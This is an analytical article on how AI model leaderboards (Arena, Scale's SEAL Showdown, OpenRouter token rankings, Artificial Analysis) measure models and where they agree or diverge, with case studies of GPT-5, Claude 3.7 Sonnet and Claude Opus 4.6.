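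### Showdown's rules and its current state

Several of Showdown's rules respond to complaints in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Scale cites. Scale lists only publicly available models and shows each one's score for at least 30 days. It promises to announce removals 30 days ahead, with a countdown on the leaderboard, and to keep a public list of removed models. This would prevent the unannounced removals that Singh and colleagues found on Arena.

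Scale also promises never to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, and to wait 60 days before sharing similar data. The delay stops developers from training on the newest prompts. It does less to stop them from learning voters' preferences, such as a taste for long answers, which are unlikely to change in two months. This is a practical concern because Scale sells training data.

The last known additions to the text leaderboard were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models, which Scale AI added on 20 November 2025. *Voice Showdown* (Gu, Gosai and Siegel, 2026) announced a version for spoken conversations the following March. By then Showdown had collected 29 million prompts from more than 300,000 users, and Scale was opening a waiting list for the app to the public. The waiting list could bring in people who don't work for Scale, but those who sign up to try new AI models may well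 be the hobbyists Gu wanted to avoid relying on.

It is unclear whether Scale still updates Showdown's text ranking. In autumn 2026 the company's research site, Scale Labs, listed current models such as Gemini 4 Argon on its other leaderboards, but Showdown has a separate page. If Scale has added nothing to the ranking since November 2025, it does not help readers choose between current models.

### Developers' choices as votes

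OpenRouter lets developers switch between hundreds of models without rewriting their programs for each company's system. It publishes each model's total tokens for the last day, week and month.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in April 2025 that these totals could become a leading way to evaluate models. In the post that Willison quoted, Karpathy said that OpenRouter's customers have real tasks, run their own private tests and have an incentive to choose well, so when they pick a model they are "directly voting for some combo of capability+cost". A business won't keep paying for a model that breaks its software, even if the model's chatty style might win votes on Arena. Karpathy did not think OpenRouter was "there just yet", because it needed more use, and of more kinds.

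Willison found that the rankings matched his sense of which models were useful, but pointed out that a single large customer could change them by switching models. The monthly ranking he reproduced had Claude 3.7 Sonnet first with 1.21 trillion tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash second with 1.04 trillion. A customer who moved 85 billion tokens from Claude to Gemini, less than 4% of the two models' combined traffic, would have produced a tie.

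First place is now much harder for one customer to change. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* gave the leading model 65 trillion tokens for the week ending 22 November 2026 and the second 15.4 trillion, so a customer would have to move almost 25 trillion tokens a week from the first to the second to close the gap. Willison's objection still applies to lower places, since only 50 billion tokens a week separated fifth from sixth earlier that month.

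### What a token count measures

Suppose an agent, a program that uses a model to do a task in many steps, sends the same 10,000-token file with each of ten requests. That uses 100,000 tokens, as many as fifty people each having one 2,000-token chat. The count would be the same if the agent failed, and a model that needed twenty requests instead of ten would be credited with twice as many tokens.

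Most of the text that OpenRouter counts is customers' input. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that the average request had grown to more than 6,000 tokens of input and about 400 of output, so input made up roughly 94% of the total. Coding requests often had more than 20,000 tokens of input, so a model that is popular for coding can rise quickly in the ranking with relatively few users.

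OpenRouter discloses most of this. It warns in *AI Model Rankings* that the rankings "measure adoption, not quality", and that companies' models split text into tokens differently. The rankings also leave out requests that customers keep private. The table shows weekly totals, in trillions of tokens, from OpenRouter in late October 2026 and from its *LLM Rankings* in the first half of November.

| Model | Developer | Late October | November |
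|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 17.4 | 17.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 13.8 | 12.1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (free) | MiniMax | 12.6 | Outside top ten |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (paid) | MiniMax | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 8.2 | 6.8 |

MiniMax's two rows show how much a free offer can increase a model's use. In October customers ran more than eight times as much text through the free version as through the paid one, and the free version ranked fourth. By November the free version had left the top ten, and the paid version had gained only about 3 trillion tokens. Karpathy's argument is much weaker for free models, because developers can try them without paying.

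Price has a similar effect among paid models. $1,000 buys 100 million tokens from a model that costs $10 per million, but 2 billion from one that costs 50 cents per million. Two customers who spend the same amount can differ twentyfold in their effect on the ranking. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund estimated that OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled after March 2026 while its revenue per token fell by about 60%. Over the same period, Chinese open-source models grew from a small fraction of its traffic to more than half.

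A ranking by spending would look different. Anthropic was fifth by number of requests in early November, with 5.8%, but according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026), 30 November was the first day of 2026 on which customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's. Spending has the opposite bias, since it favours expensive models, but it is closer to what Karpathy had in mind because it shows what customers were willing to pay.

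OpenRouter now uses different units for different rankings. Its main leaderboard still counts tokens, but its comparison of models by task uses each model's share of spending. The market-share chart, which compares companies, counted tokens early in 2026 and had changed to requests by September. Counting requests removes the advantage of very long inputs, although an agent that makes a hundred small requests is still counted a hundred times.

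### The 100-trillion-token study

*State of AI* is the most detailed public account of what OpenRouter's customers do. Three of its five authors worked for OpenRouter and the other two for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in both OpenRouter and Arena. All five therefore had some interest in presenting OpenRouter's traffic as important. Outsiders can't check the underlying records.

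Aubakirova and colleagues analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic, mainly from November 2024 to November 2025. They saw only metadata, such as the time of a request, the model and the number of tokens, and not the prompts or answers. They could tell how long a customer had used a model, but not whether its answers were good.

The study determined what people used models for from labels that OpenRouter gave to about 0.25% of prompts and responses. A classifier chose each label based on at most the first 1,000 characters of the prompt. Customers had to agree to the labelling and received lower prices in return, so the sample probably under-represents companies with confidential work. By these labels, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. The later figure is more reliable because consistent labelling began only in May 2025.

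Open-weight models had grown to about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. Roleplay, such as interactive fiction and games, made up roughly half of their traffic, so their token counts reflected entertainment at least as much as coding. The one-third share is already out of date. In the week ending 22 November 2026, six Chinese models alone processed 111 of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global.

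The study's list of total tokens by developer almost certainly covers only open-weight models, and so leaves out most of what OpenAI and Google sold. The list appears in a discussion of open-weight models, and its entries add up to 33.8 trillion tokens, about a third of the traffic. DeepSeek is first with 14.37 trillion and OpenAI is fifth with 1.65 trillion. Anthropic is missing, even though its models accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period.

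The study also suggests that many developers stay with a model instead of choosing again with every request. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think that developers build their software around the first model that solves their problem and then have little reason to switch. This loyalty is a good sign for the model, but it also means that this month's token counts partly reflect choices made months ago, when the alternatives were worse.

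OpenRouter's traffic excludes everyone who buys directly from a laboratory or through a cloud company, uses an app such as ChatGPT, or runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues nonetheless call it a "representative cross-section" of how people use models. OpenRouter's customers also probably compare models and prices more than most buyers do, because a business that has settled on one supplier has less need for a service that makes switching easy. This makes their choices better informed but less typical of the market.

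## Where the rankings agree and where they part

A rank correlation measures how similarly two rankings order the same models. It runs from 1 for the same order to -1 for the reverse order, with 0 meaning no relation. Spearman's version depends on how many places each model moves between the rankings, while Kendall's is the share of pairs of models that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

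### Measured agreement

In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated Spearman correlations with Arena for nine models of spring 2024, from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2 70B.

| Evaluation | Marking | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Program | -0.15 |
| GPQA | Program | 0.37 |
| MMLU | Program | 0.56 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Model judge | 0.82 |
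| MT-Bench | Model judge | 0.83 |
| ArenaHard | Model judge | 0.86 |

The three tests that use open-ended questions and a model judge ranked models in an order much closer to Arena's than the three with fixed answers did. ArenaHard had an advantage because its questions come from Arena's users. Zhao and colleagues' own system, in which models write the questions, debate the answers and judge the debates, reached 0.92.

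Nine models are very few for comparing rankings. Even if two rankings of nine models were unrelated, their correlation would typically be about 0.35 above or below zero. The figure for the Open LLM Leaderboard is even less reliable, because it probably covers six models at most. Three of the nine were closed models, which that leaderboard didn't accept. The figure doesn't show that Arena's voters preferred worse models.

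*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, March 2026) found less agreement on the ranking of 22 newer models. The study used 750 prompts from a later version of ArenaHard, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. To save money, such tests usually compare every model with one fixed opponent, the anchor. The researchers tried all 22 models as the anchor, and the resulting rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Arena's, which means the judge and Arena's voters agreed on the order of about 74% of pairs. The correlation was lowest, at 0.32, when the anchor was o3, the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about two-thirds of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared.

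Kendall correlations are usually lower than Spearman correlations. For data that follow a bell curve, 0.48 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.67, so the fall from 0.86 is smaller than it looks. The anchor explains only part of the disagreement, since the same rankings correlated at 0.90 on average with the judge's own ranking from all possible pairings. The judge was fairly consistent, but its preferences differed from those of Arena's voters.

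### The leaders in November 2026

The next table compares eight prominent models. The Arena places are from 22 November. The Artificial Analysis scores are from about the same day, as copied in LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, and the places count each model once, at its best setting. OpenRouter's token totals are for a week in mid-November, before Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. "High", "xHigh" and "Max" are levels of reasoning effort, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

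| Model and setting | Arena | Artificial Analysis | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 (1527) | 4 (60.1) | Outside top ten (0.5 trillion) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2 (1520) | Below 5 (50.5) | Outside top ten |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 3 (1512) | 3 (61.5) | Not yet released |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 4 (1512) | Below 5 (43.7) | Outside top ten |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High on Arena, Max on Artificial Analysis) | 5 (1507) | 5 (59.1) | 6 (7.0 trillion) |
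| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 (1502) | 1 (64.8) | Outside top ten (0.75 trillion) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | Outside top 15 | 2 (62.2) | Not yet released |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (Max on Artificial Analysis) | Outside top 15 | Below 5 (32.4) | 1 (58.0 trillion) |

Opus 5.5 is the only one of the eight models that does well on all three. The first six models have both an Arena place and an Artificial Analysis score. For these six, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is -0.26 (own calculation). The rankings put six of the fifteen pairs in the same order and the other nine in opposite orders. With so few models, this is compatible with no relation between the rankings.

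Adding two much weaker models raises the correlation substantially, to 0.48 (own calculation), although the order of the six leaders does not change. The two are Reflection's Beam 1.0, which was 117th on Arena and scored 17.7 on Artificial Analysis, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which was 149th and scored 13.6. A high correlation across a wide range of models mostly means that both rankings separate strong models from weak ones.

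A simple formula shows why. Suppose each ranking measures a model's general strength plus an error of its own. If strengths vary by *s* and errors by *e* (both as standard deviations), the correlation between the two sets of scores is

s² / (s² + e²).

If the errors are 20 points and model strengths vary by 100, the correlation is 10,000 / 10,400, or 0.96. Among leaders whose strengths vary by only 10 points, the same errors lower it to 100 / 500, or 0.2.

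Some of the error is due to chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that it takes 617 informative comparisons to reliably detect that one model beats another 55% of the time. By the same method, it takes about 15,500 to detect a 51% win rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's expected win rate against Argon was 51%, but Carbon had fewer than 4,500 votes against all opponents combined. Claude Opus 4.6 was two points above Opus 4.7 on Arena, but slightly below it, at 155.6 to 156.3, on an index that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Both differences are well within the margins of error, so the order of the two models means little in either ranking.

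The rest of the disagreement arises because the rankings measure different things, so more votes would not remove it. On 22 October, according to LLM Reference, a site that copies Arena's scores, Gemini 4 Argon led Arena with 1517 points and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was 27th with 1480. The margin of error was about 7 points for each model, so the gap was real, but it means only that Argon would win about 55% of their matchups. On Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher, with 54.7 to Argon's 50.5.

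The reasoning setting can affect a score more than the choice of model does. In LLMBase's copy of the Artificial Analysis scores, Opus 5.5 scored 34.8 at low effort and 59.1 at maximum effort, while GPT-6.2 Astra ranged from 45.7 to 62.2. Two rankings that list the same model may therefore have tested it at different reasoning settings.

### GPT-5 on SEAL Showdown

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, did very well on capability tests. It scored 68.5 on Artificial Analysis, and its successor, GPT-5.1, scored only slightly higher, at 69.7, that November. But when Scale AI added GPT-5 to Showdown the same month, the model ranked 19th of 22 entries at its default medium effort, with style control applied. GPT-5 Chat, the version without reasoning that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, tied for first.

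Scale also collected votes on the other two effort levels. With style control, GPT-5 ranked 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. Scale said the pattern also held without style control, but it was much weaker, with low and medium effort tied for 18th and high effort 20th. Showdown's style control offsets voters' preference for slow-loading answers, so it may have lowered the rankings of the models that spent longest thinking, though Scale did not test that explanation.

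It did test two others. One was that GPT-5, which OpenAI had designed largely for coding, suffered because Showdown's users mostly asked about other things. Scale used a language model to separate coding prompts from the rest and ranked the models on each group:

| Model | Coding | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 18 | 17 |
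| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 17 |

GPT-5 gained little or nothing on coding prompts, but DeepSeek-R1 rose 11 places. This suggests that ranking models separately on coding prompts could reveal a coding specialist, at least if it does well on coding questions in a chat.

The other explanation was that GPT-5 did badly because it usually joined a conversation that another model had begun. Scale asked annotators to write prompts to compare GPT-5 with other models, and collected 846 comparisons. (The counts it gives for individual opponents add up to 918, and it doesn't explain the difference.) Leaving out ties, GPT-5 won 25% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 26% with Claude Opus 4.1 and 31% with the older GPT-4.1. It clearly lost to nine of the twelve opponents. Its results against o3 (45%), Llama 4 Maverick (46%) and o4-mini (53%) were too close to call, because each rests on fewer than 80 comparisons.

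This makes the conversation setting an unlikely main cause. Easy everyday prompts are a less likely cause too, since Scale's annotators were trying to expose differences between the models. But they still judged answers in a chat. Scale acknowledged that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 for developers' software and for agents, and that Showdown's coding prompts may not resemble such work. The experiment could not show whether GPT-5 would have won on long tasks with tools.

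Arena's voters preferred reasoning models, so a general dislike of them does not explain the result either. The next table compares Showdown's style-controlled rankings from November 2025 with Arena's rankings a year later. Arena's rank numbers are much higher because it lists 427 models, so only the direction of each difference matters.

| Model | Showdown, no reasoning | Showdown, reasoning | Arena, no reasoning | Arena, reasoning |
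|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 4 | 81 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 6 | 92 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 9 | 153 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 11 | 186 | 169 |
| GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5 (high effort) | 1 | 21 | 126 | 113 |

In all five cases, reasoning lowered a model's place on Showdown and raised it on Arena. The Spearman correlation between the two boards is only 0.39 across the 18 entries that appear on both in the same or closely related versions (own calculation). Scale concluded from the GPT-5 results that performance on capability tests does not translate directly into users' preferences. That seems right, but preferences also differ between sites. The two sites have different voters, and those on Showdown vote in the middle of their own conversations. Either difference could matter, as could the adjustment for loading time, and nobody has separated the effects of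 the three.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025

In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 20th on Arena but first in OpenRouter's monthly ranking by token usage. Fixed benchmarks at the time placed it closer to its OpenRouter rank. On HELM Capabilities, launched the month before, it was a close second overall and the best model on two of the five benchmarks.

A shortage of early votes can't explain its low place on Arena, because later votes did not improve its position. In November 2026 it was 207th, three places below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it had replaced. The version with reasoning ranked higher, at 189th, but still not among the leaders of its time.

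Coding is a plausible explanation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's popularity on OpenRouter. Most of the spending on programming in Aubakirova and colleagues' study went to Anthropic's models, and long coding requests count heavily in a token ranking. But OpenRouter did not yet label its traffic consistently, so there is no good record of what customers used the model for in April. A few large customers may also have accounted for much of the total, as Willison warned. A low price can't explain the model's popularity, because it cost far more per token than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was second.

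The reason for its low rank on Arena is even less certain. Chat prompts may have been too easy to show its strengths, or voters may have found its answers plain. Both explanations are guesses, and they would be easier to assess if Arena's visitors and OpenRouter's customers voted on the same difficult coding tasks.

### Claude Opus 4.6 after its successors

The rankings at first agreed about Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* named it and GPT-5.2 as the two most intelligent models. Later that month, Google's new model took the lead there with 57 points to Opus 4.6's 53, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In April, the versions of Opus 4.6 with and without reasoning held the first two places on Arena, according to the Japanese bank MUFG's *ArenaAI global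 ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026).

| 2026 | Arena | Artificial Analysis | OpenRouter, weekly tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | | 2 | |
| April | 1 and 2 | | 6 |
| September | 2 | Outside top ten | Outside top ten |
| November | 7 | Below 5 | Outside top ten |

By September the rankings disagreed sharply about Opus 4.6. Arena gave it 1505 points around that time, one point less than Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5. But OpenRouter's 15 September list of the ten models with the highest Artificial Analysis scores did not include it. Claude Fable 5.1 led that list with 53.4, and the tenth model scored 43.8. These scores are not comparable with the 53 that Opus 4.6 received in February, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between.

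Opus 4.6 stayed above its successors on Arena. It had 1503 points in November, while in October Opus 4.8 had 1482 and Opus 5 had 1491, each with a margin of error of about 4 or 5 points. Sampling error doesn't explain these gaps, but voters' preference for Opus 4.6 was slight. The scores imply that it would win about 53% of matchups with Opus 4.8 and 52% with Opus 5. On Artificial Analysis, Opus 5 was fourth in September. The reasoning setting explains little of Opus 4.6's high position on Arena, since it had 1496 points there even without reasoning.

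The most likely cause is that the newer models improved mainly at work that chat voters rarely see. Artificial Analysis had just added a test of automated office work and a harder test of command-line tasks. Arena's own boards partly support this explanation. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Fable 5 was 16.6% above the average model on Agent Arena in July, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 8.7% above it. A month or two later, Fable 5 led Opus 4.6 by only one point on the text board. In November, Fable 5.2 also ranked higher on the web-development and agent boards than on the text board. This evidence is indirect, because Agent Arena also uses different measures from the text board, and none of these comparisons tests Opus 4.6 on the same agent tasks as its successors.

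Two other explanations are conjecture. Opus 4.6 may have answered most everyday questions well enough that later models had little room to improve, or voters may have liked its tone, which style control doesn't adjust for.

Price could not have influenced Arena's voters, who pay nothing, but it may have affected usage on OpenRouter. Opus 4.6's fall from sixth place there doesn't show that customers left, because its traffic could have more than doubled and it would still have dropped out of the top ten. It had 1.02 trillion tokens a week in April, and by mid-September the tenth-placed model had 2.43 trillion.
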